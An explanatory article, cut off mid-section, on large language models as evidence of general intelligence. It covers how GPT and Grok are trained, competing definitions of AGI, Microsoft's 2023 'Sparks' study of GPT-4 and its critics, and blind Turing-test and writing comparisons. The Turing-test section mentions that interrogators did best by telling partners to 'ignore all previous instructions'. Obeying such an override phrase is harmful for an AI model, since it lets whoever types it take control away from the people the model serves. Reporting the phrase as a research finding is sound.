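# Large language models as evidence of progress toward general intelligence: GPT, Grok and their limits

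## How language models are built and what "general intelligence" means

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it first to predict the next piece of text, and then to answer questions, reason through problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT series and SpaceXAI's Grok are two well-known model families. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability, but researchers and companies define it differently enough to reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In late 2026, the best language models match or exceed experts in parts of mathematics, programming and office work, but still fail at some things that most people find easy. The significance of this uneven record for AGI depends partly on how the models acquire their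 abilities and partly on the definition used.

### From predicting text to doing work

A model reads text as tokens, which are often short words and sometimes fragments of longer ones. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The bakery had closed, so she came home without any", a half-trained model might give "bread" a probability of 0.60, "cake" 0.15 and "money" 0.05, and spread the remaining 0.20 over all other tokens. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, so it is about 0.51 if that token is "bread" and about 3.0 if it is "money". The penalty would be zero if the model had put all its probability on the right token.

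The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading all the earlier ones, and the sum runs over every position. The training algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the text supplies its own answers.

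Although prediction is a narrow task in form, it calls for many different abilities because the text covers almost everything people write about. The surest way to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" is to multiply. Keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move in the record of a chess game, and translating helps it predict a French sentence printed beside its English original. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed in September 2026 for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, calls language an "AGI-complete" task because a system has to acquire a good deal of knowledge about the world, along with grammar, to master it. Musser points out that a person with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do arithmetic or play chess, whereas a language model has no clear division between its linguistic and reasoning abilities.

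Training on one objective can therefore produce many abilities, but it doesn't guarantee any particular one. The loss is an average, so a wrong digit in a multiplication adds only one token's penalty among thousands, and a skill that the text seldom requires has little influence on the weights. A model can also lower its loss by memorising common passages or learning surface patterns that usually work.

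Pre-training produces a network that continues text plausibly. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because some web pages are lists of questions. Post-training teaches it to respond instead. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of good responses, using the same prediction loss as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people or from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences.

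For some problems, a program can do the rating by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at such a problem and two succeed. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. One common method then raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful attempts, which beat the average by 0.75, and lowers it for the tokens in the six failures, which fell short by 0.25. No person needs to show the model how to solve the problem. The method works best where answers are easy to check, which is one plausible reason models are strongest in mathematics and programming.

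SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes a fairly typical training sequence. The company pre-trained the model on public data, internally generated data and data it had secured rights to. It then gave the model "supplemental training" on engineering texts, model-generated material about reasoning and technical concepts, and anonymised records of programmers working in Cursor, an AI code editor. For fine-tuning, SpaceXAI had Grok 4.5 models write worked examples and used automated checks to discard the bad ones. Reinforcement learning then covered office work, general coding and specially built environments for tasks such as web development and computer-aided design. Current models have therefore directly practised many of the kinds of work they are later tested on, so it is no longer accurate to describe them as "trained only to predict text".

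Reinforcement learning also produced the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A standard network uses about the same amount of computation for each token, which limits what a model can work out if it has to answer at once. If it writes a few thousand tokens first, it gets more computation and a place to keep partial results, and it can go back over a step that failed. Users can often set how much reasoning a model does. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 53.0% on EEBench, a test of circuit and chip design, at its "high" effort setting and 60.0% at the next setting up, with the same weights.

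Tools further extend what the model can do. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the web or run a program, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This software, called the harness, controls what the model sees and which tools it has. In long tasks, it also controls which notes are kept from one step to the next.

A test score therefore measures a model and its harness together. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that kept OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The first score is better for comparing models under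 equal conditions, while the second is closer to what the complete system can do. Developers are also making models and harnesses harder to separate. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the company trained Grok 4.7 specifically to work with its Grok Bot harness.

### The GPT and Grok lines

Grok comes from the company Elon Musk founded as xAI. The company now trades as SpaceXAI, which it describes as a business name of XAI LLC, and it uses the two names interchangeably. Older test results usually appear under the name xAI.

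| Model | Date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | Could pick up a task from a few examples in its input |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Accepted images as well as text |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Combined quick answers and longer reasoning in one system |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's president linked its release to "the AGI era" |
| GPT-6.2 | By November 2026 | Successor to GPT-6, in more than one version |
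| Grok 1 | November 2023 | xAI's first model |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reasoning model with training in the use of tools |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | First model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Longer supplemental training |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning |

The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Musser. Moon (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.5 on 9 July in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. GPT-6.2 was released no later than November 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis published scores for GPT-6.2 Sol in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Names like Sol and Astra distinguish models of different size and price within one generation, so "GPT-6.2" alone can be ambiguous.

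Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Grok 4.6 extends the Grok 4.5 family, while Grok 4.7 has a new base model despite the small increase in number.

### What would count as general intelligence

After the release of Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same in more personal terms. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. The idea of testing a machine's intelligence by its behaviour is much older.

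*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaces the question "Can machines think?", which Turing thought too vague to answer, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Most later versions ask only whether a judge can tell a machine from a person. Morris and colleagues object that in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some forms of it. They still keep Turing's central idea of asking what a machine can do and leaving aside whether it really thinks.

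A mathematical definition removes the human judge altogether. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is the program, animal or person being tested. An environment μ is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward, such as a game, a puzzle or an exam. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which never exceeds 1. E is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit, so a 10-bit environment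 has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in E, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

The weighting follows Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that carry most of the weight.

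The formula gives specialized systems low scores by design. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that a simple program that only records which action has brought reward after each observation would score higher. They also note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to adapt it.

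The formula has serious limits as a measure of actual models. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the formula is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. This objection matters because different weights could rank the same agents differently. The scale also has no reference point for human intelligence. Legg and Hutter question whether people would score especially well, since so much of the brain serves the particular senses humans have.

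In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues against measuring performance alone. He says that a developer can produce any level of skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, and that the skill is therefore weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how far the tasks depart from that experience. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

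In Chollet's formal scheme, an "intelligent system" generates a "skill program" during training, and only the finished skill program takes part in the evaluation that follows. In his example of a network that plays games, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Under this scheme, a finished language model looks more like a product of intelligence than something that has it. The classification is not clean, though, because a model that works out an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its input does some learning itself.

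By this standard, the amount of text used to train language models counts against them. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed, similarly complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. The definition is hard to turn into a test. Chollet proposed a set of visual puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI series, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The same paper finds the opposite risk in performance-based definitions, some of which are so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

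Two other definitions use people as the standard. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". An advantage of this definition is that paid work can be observed. Morris and colleagues reply that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear market price, and that law or custom may keep a system from doing a job it is capable of. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers more loosely to systems "generally smarter than humans", and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles emphasize AGI less than the charter did.

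*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", assessed across ten domains taken from a leading theory of human cognitive abilities. Matching one educated person is a lower bar than the charter's, which covers most of the economy. The definition also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so a model could meet it and still be unable to replace specialists. But it includes ordinary capacities, such as forming lasting memories of recent events, that an employer might never test separately. A model that lacked them could fall short of the definition and still do a great deal of valuable work.

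### Breadth and level

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how many things a system can do with how well it does them. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic, and making it faster would not make it more general. In Musser's comparison, the first large language models were barely articulate yet general. An early chatbot like ChatGPT would attempt a poem, a tax question or a short program, often with mediocre results.

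Morris and colleagues build their definition on this distinction. They classify a system as narrow or general, and separately rank its performance. "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system earns the level that it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including the task of learning new skills, whatever its best results may be. In September 2023 they judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at most other things, mathematics included, and so placed it overall at "Emerging AGI". (Calculator software they put at Level 0, "No AI", so they would not call it superhuman as Musser does. Both treat it as narrow.)

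Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks make up their scheme's general category or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, consider the division into narrow and general too coarse. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they replace it with five degrees of generality based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), says that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

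No tester can examine every task, so any judgement about breadth extrapolates from a sample of tasks. This usually works for people. Chollet observes that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could use the same ability to learn other things. The inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue, because the learning and ingenuity were its engineers'. A language model fits neither case well. It uses the same weights to write programs and draft legal memos, which suggests some shared ability, but its developers have given it far more text than any person could read and direct practice at many of the tasks on which it excels. Any assessment of GPT, Grok and their competitors therefore has to establish when strength in some domains is evidence of strength in the rest, which no single high score can show.

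## The 2023 Microsoft study of GPT-4

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft researchers published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 155 pages on an early version of the model. Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues argued that GPT-4 was an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times, Microsoft was the first major technology company to publish a paper making such a bold claim. The researchers based their claim on the range of new and difficult tasks GPT-4 could handle without special prompting, in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and judged its performance to be close to a person's.

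### Why the researchers made up their own tasks

The team got access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022, when its existence was still secret. Bubeck said in an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that standard benchmarks were of little use to them because OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training data, and any published test might have been in it. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench collection of tests to detect this, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that the model had been trained on all of BIG-bench. The code must have been somewhere in the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of the questions were there with it.

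Tests written for people had a different fault. GPT-4 passed mock interviews on a practice site for programming jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and it outscored every human user of the site on the Amazon questions. Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers assume that a candidate will remember tomorrow what happened today, but GPT-4 started every session with no memory of earlier ones.

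The researchers wrote new tasks, often followed a good answer with a variation of the task, and judged the results themselves. They chose which abilities to examine using a definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The definition has no scale or pass mark, unlike the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed later in 2023.

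### The experiments

One task was to describe a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers wanted a combination that no web page would contain, so that the model would have nothing to copy. In This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, Bubeck compares two answers. ChatGPT, the older system, balanced the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4 laid the book flat, arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and added the laptop, the bottle and finally the nail, which stood point up on the bottle cap. GPT-4 may have worked this out from facts that appear often in its training text, such as that eggs break and that wide, flat things belong at the bottom. But combining such facts correctly is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so the result would still be some evidence of reasoning.

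The best-known experiment was inspired by Bubeck's three-year-old daughter, who loved unicorns. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language that produces figures from written commands. The version he was testing had learned only from text, but it produced a crude unicorn with an oval body, rectangles for legs and a yellow triangle for a horn. Ece Kamar, another of the researchers, assumed that it had memorised somebody's code. To check, the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn, turned the figure to face the other way and gave the code to a new session of GPT-4, which put the horn back on the head. Memorisation could explain the original drawing, but it explains the repair much less well, because the model had to identify the head among several shapes in a figure that had just been altered. How often GPT-4 would have managed this with other animals or edits is unknown.

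The researchers worried that GPT-4 had seen thousands of programs that call well-known software, so they tested its tool use with functions they had invented and described in the prompt. Bubeck says the model could read such a description and use the function straight away. The paper also reports that when GPT-4 was given text-handling functions that worked in reverse, it called them as if they worked normally. This failure is more informative than the successes because the instructions required different behaviour from the familiar pattern, and the model followed the pattern.

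Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a version of a standard psychological test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark then moves the cat to a box and leaves too. The model has to say where each man thinks the cat is when they both come back. A system that tracked only the cat's location would say "box" for both men, and one that had learned the usual answer to such stories might say "basket" for both. GPT-4 said basket for John and box for Mark. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing.

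Bubeck said he could not tell GPT-4's grasp of other minds from an adult's. This evidence did not support so strong a claim, because a model can pass these tests for poor reasons. Ullman (2023) had shown this a month earlier with GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. On the original cat story, GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 98% probability that John would look in the basket. Ullman then made the containers transparent, so that John would see the cat as he came in, and the model still put 94% on the basket. When Ullman asked where Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would look, it put 99% on the basket.

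GPT-4 got the question about Mark right, which was a real improvement. Its general ability to reason about beliefs is harder to establish. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the existing collections of belief tests. The studies the survey reviews also disagree. In one, GPT-4 matched humans on false beliefs and outperformed them on irony and other non-literal speech. In another, it solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do.

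In mathematics, Bubeck's team began with a request to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The proof itself is in countless textbooks, so the new part was to keep the argument valid while meeting a constraint that no textbook imposes. A harder problem concerned a function g on the positive numbers with the property that every x has exactly one partner y for which

g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy

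GPT-4 had to show that g(x) = x² is the only continuous function that satisfies the problem's condition. It argued by contradiction that if g(x) were greater than x² for some x whose partner is y, then g(y) would have to be less than y², since otherwise the sum would exceed 2xy. It did not explain why the sum would exceed 2xy. The reason is that x² + y² is never less than 2xy, because the difference between them is (x − y)², which cannot be negative. Nobody had decided in advance how to grade such a gap. The researchers called the proof correct. One reader who checked it online first called it wrong, then settled on "incomplete" after other readers supplied the missing line.

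### Where GPT-4 failed, and what reasoning models changed

GPT-4 could solve some Olympiad-level problems but still made mistakes adding two numbers. One example in the paper is 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, which equals 41,170. A model that starts with the answer must write the 4 before it has written down either product. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the intermediate steps first, its accuracy on problems of this form rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

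The researchers traced the problem to word-by-word generation, which gives the model nowhere to try things out before it answers. Bubeck's favourite demonstration was a puzzle in which the model must change one digit in an equation such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 to reach a different total. If the target were 615, a person might notice that the total has to rise by 27, then change the 21 to 22. GPT-4 tended to pick a digit at random. Its wrong choice then became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further mistakes to justify that choice.

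The same weakness appeared in writing when the ending depended on the beginning. The researchers asked for a poem whose last sentence repeated the words of the first in reverse order. This requires choosing a first sentence that also makes sense in reverse, and GPT-4 did not. It may also have misunderstood the instruction, so the poem is weaker evidence about planning than the arithmetic problems, where the model improved once it could write down partial results.

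That improvement also suggested a remedy. GPT-4 did worst when it answered without writing out its steps, and reasoning models write out theirs without being told to. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions are long arguments that require planning.

Reasoning has also helped models answer questions about people's beliefs. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories using the principles of Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have been trained on the originals. They tested models including GPT-5 and Grok 4, and ran Claude, Anthropic's model, with its reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning models were less affected by changes to the stories and the wording. De Haan and colleagues think that these models have become more reliable at finding the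 right solution, but doubt that the models reason about minds in a fundamentally new way.

Other gaps on Bubeck's list have little to do with thinking time. He said that GPT-4 would qualify as AGI in the full sense if it had lasting memory and could easily learn new concepts. A model loses what it works out in its written reasoning when the session ends, unless the software running it saves a note, and saving a note doesn't change the model's weights. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4 also gave the location of the McDonald's at Seattle's airport as gate C2, when it was at B3. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, though a search tool can.

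### Objections and replies

In *The Sparks of AGI?*, Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, argued that nobody could test the paper's central claim while OpenAI kept the training data secret. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on users' experiments, so a task might be new only the first time somebody tried it. The made-up tasks only partly answered the first point, because Bubeck could be confident that no TikZ unicorn existed online but could not search the training data to check. The concern about training data was justified for GPT-4 in at least one field, programming. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes a benchmark on which the model did exceptionally well on problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

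The researchers had also tested a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released to the public. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said the released system was less powerful. An outsider who repeated an experiment and got a worse answer had therefore not refuted the original result. This is probably the most serious objection, since it applies even if one trusts the researchers completely, and none of their replies resolves it.

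Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies using the research format for publicity, and noted that the researchers acknowledge in the introduction that their approach is subjective and informal. Bubeck's defence of judging without an answer key is reasonable for tasks such as writing a film review, where comparing the model's review with an existing one doesn't help because the new one may be better. But the researchers could still have asked for drawings of fifty animals, counted the successes, and used judges who did not know which system had made each drawing.

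Emily M. Bender, a linguist, questioned whether the tests measured intelligence. She said in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that a bar exam is meant to test whether a person has the knowledge a lawyer needs, and that nobody has shown it measures anything comparable in a language model. Bubeck says much the same about job interviews. They disagree about whether the same problem applies to good answers to unfamiliar questions. Bender also criticized the source of the definition, a statement published during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about IQ and race, because the statement endorses claims about differences in average IQ between racial groups. The list of abilities that the paper borrowed from it does not depend on those claims.

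Microsoft had a financial interest in the findings, having invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Bubeck and Lee said they chose the word "sparks" partly because it would capture other researchers' imagination. But some of the team had started out as sceptics. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, expected to find that GPT-4 was bluffing and changed his mind after long conversations with it about mathematics. Lee had worried that Microsoft was spending too much on the technology, and even after the cat story he would not say that the model truly understood. Their changes of mind make it less likely that they set out to advertise a product, but people with no stake in the results still need to repeat the work.

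Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), found the phenomena interesting and the claims "really over-the-top". That seems about right for a study of this kind. One success on a truly new task refutes the view that a model can only repeat its training text, and free exploration is a good way to find such cases. It also turned up failures, especially in planning, that people might not have thought to build a benchmark for. But it can't show that a model has a general skill. Ullman imagines a machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, but the one failure is good evidence that it never learned to multiply.

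Exploration can find many successes and a revealing failure, but only systematic variation shows which is typical. Mitchell points out that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design such controls, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted them. Bubeck himself proposed asking a model to prove a theorem that no person knew how to prove. This would avoid most of these disputes, because the proof could not be in the training data and a program could check it. GPT-4 could not do this, but later models have.

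## Blind comparisons with people in conversation and writing

Bubeck's team knew that a machine had written the answers they were judging. In a blind comparison, judges don't know which work is by a person and which is by a model. Language models now do well in such comparisons, both in live conversation and in short literary passages. How strongly these results suggest understanding depends on what the judges pay attention to, which researchers have also studied.

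### The three-party Turing test

In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators talked to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of conversations and actual people to be human in only 67%, so a machine's score depended partly on how suspicious the interrogators were. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the same researchers had interrogators exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was the person. Because one partner is always human, general suspicion doesn't help, and guessing gives a score of 50%.

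In the study, 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes on a split screen. The software delayed the machine's messages so that fast replies would not identify it. Some models got a minimal prompt with recent news and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later ran 15-minute games with Prolific participants only.

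| Machine | Chosen over the human, 5 minutes | Chosen over the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, minimal prompt | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | not tested |

The study included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that the interrogators could detect a machine. They could, so the scores near or above 50% did not come from blind guessing. But ELIZA also did about as well as GPT-4o, and GPT-4.5 without the persona was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group. That would be a very odd result for a test of intelligence. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect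 of an AI.

Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, since every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is fair if the question is whether the model can imitate a person, but the persona gave the model an idea of what would seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes. The researchers also chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so 73% is close to the best result they could get.

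GPT-4.5's score means that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen explain this by noting that interrogators can only compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a model with broad knowledge has to avoid showing all of it to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is now better seen as a measure of humanlikeness than as a direct measure of intelligence.

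### Longer games and another language

GPT-4-Turbo failed the test in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), which also used three parties but set no time limit. The 15-minute games suggest that time alone doesn't explain why it failed when other models passed. Llama's score among Prolific participants fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones, a drop that could be due to chance, and GPT-5 still did slightly better than its human opponents.

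Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, because models are trained on less Finnish and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. They dealt with the persona problem by giving the model the participants' instructions and having it write its own role prompt, adding only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human's. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance. The sample is too small to show much more, since the result is compatible with judges being right anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of the time. Still, it suggests that a newer model can produce for itself much of the guidance that Jones and Bergen had to supply.

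The Finnish judges often took colloquial language as a sign of a human, but they were wrong more often than right when they relied on linguistic cues. They did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, by contrast, questions about human experience were among the least useful, probably because the judges had a weaker sense than the climbers of what a real answer should contain.

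### Differences that judges overlook

People may fail to tell a model's text from a person's either because the two don't differ or because readers miss the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities using Strange Stories, a set of short tales about deception, irony, persuasion and misunderstanding. People and GPT models answered questions about the stories, and more than 3,800 people then tried to pick out the human or the AI answer from a pair.

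The judges were only modestly better than chance at telling GPT-5's answers from people's, and did worse than they had with GPT-4's. A simple statistical classifier, given features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy and GPT-4's with 98.3%. The text therefore contained detectable differences that most judges failed to use. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports a similar gap across language and vision tasks, with simple machine-learning programs far outperforming human judges.

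Passing a Turing test thus shows that a model's text is enough like a person's to fool the judges, not that the two are the same. But the classifier's success isn't evidence that the model lacks understanding. GPT-5's answers stood out for their dense punctuation and lack of typing errors, which don't affect whether an answer correctly explains why a character lied.

GPT-5 was also a much better judge than the people, but this doesn't hold for chatbots in general. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

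### Tests of understanding

An old philosophical objection to the Turing test is that a machine could pass it by surface mimicry. Segersven and Henttonen reply that fluent conversation normally takes tacit knowledge that people gain by living in a community. A model can't store a reply to every possible question, so it must combine what it has learned in new ways. But a five-minute chat about somebody's weekend requires little of this, far less than a direct test of understanding can require.

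One approach is to ask a model to explain how a sentence works. "She saw the man with the telescope" has two meanings, and a linguist can draw a tree diagram for each, with "with the telescope" attached either to "saw" or to "the man". *Large Linguistic Models* (2023, revised 2025) tests whether four models can separate the readings of ambiguous sentences, find phrases nested inside phrases of the same kind, draw the trees and work out rules about speech sounds from sets of data. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, far outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The researchers suspect that o1 benefited from writing out its steps, as a linguist would.

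Models should be compared with trained linguists on these problems, since most fluent speakers can't draw a syntax tree. GPT-4's poor results therefore don't show that it failed to understand English sentences. o1 did well, which shows skill beyond ordinary language use, though some of that skill could come from linguistics textbooks in the training data.

Invented languages reduce this problem, because the model can't have read any text in them. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), models build languages in separate stages for sounds, word formation, sentence structure and vocabulary. A model might have to mark the subject and object of every sentence by a rule that English lacks. This is more demanding than an earlier test the paper describes. In that test, ChatGPT invented languages whose word frequencies resembled those of the English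 translations, but replacing each English word with a made-up one would have given the same result.

*A moral Turing test*, a Google DeepMind publication, deals with judgements that often have no single right answer, unlike the questions on irony and false beliefs that gave GPT-4 mixed results. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one, and said whether they agreed. They guessed right more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. Overall they didn't prefer the human justifications, and in especially hard moral cases they preferred the models'. Their agreement suggests that the models had identified considerations that people find relevant, though it doesn't prove that the moral reasoning was sound.

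### Literary writing

A model can pass a Turing test by sounding ordinary, which doesn't help much in fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, they all received the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen.

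The researchers also trained 30 versions of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author except the passage that the writers were imitating. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of passages. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the AI passage. The shares for the prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

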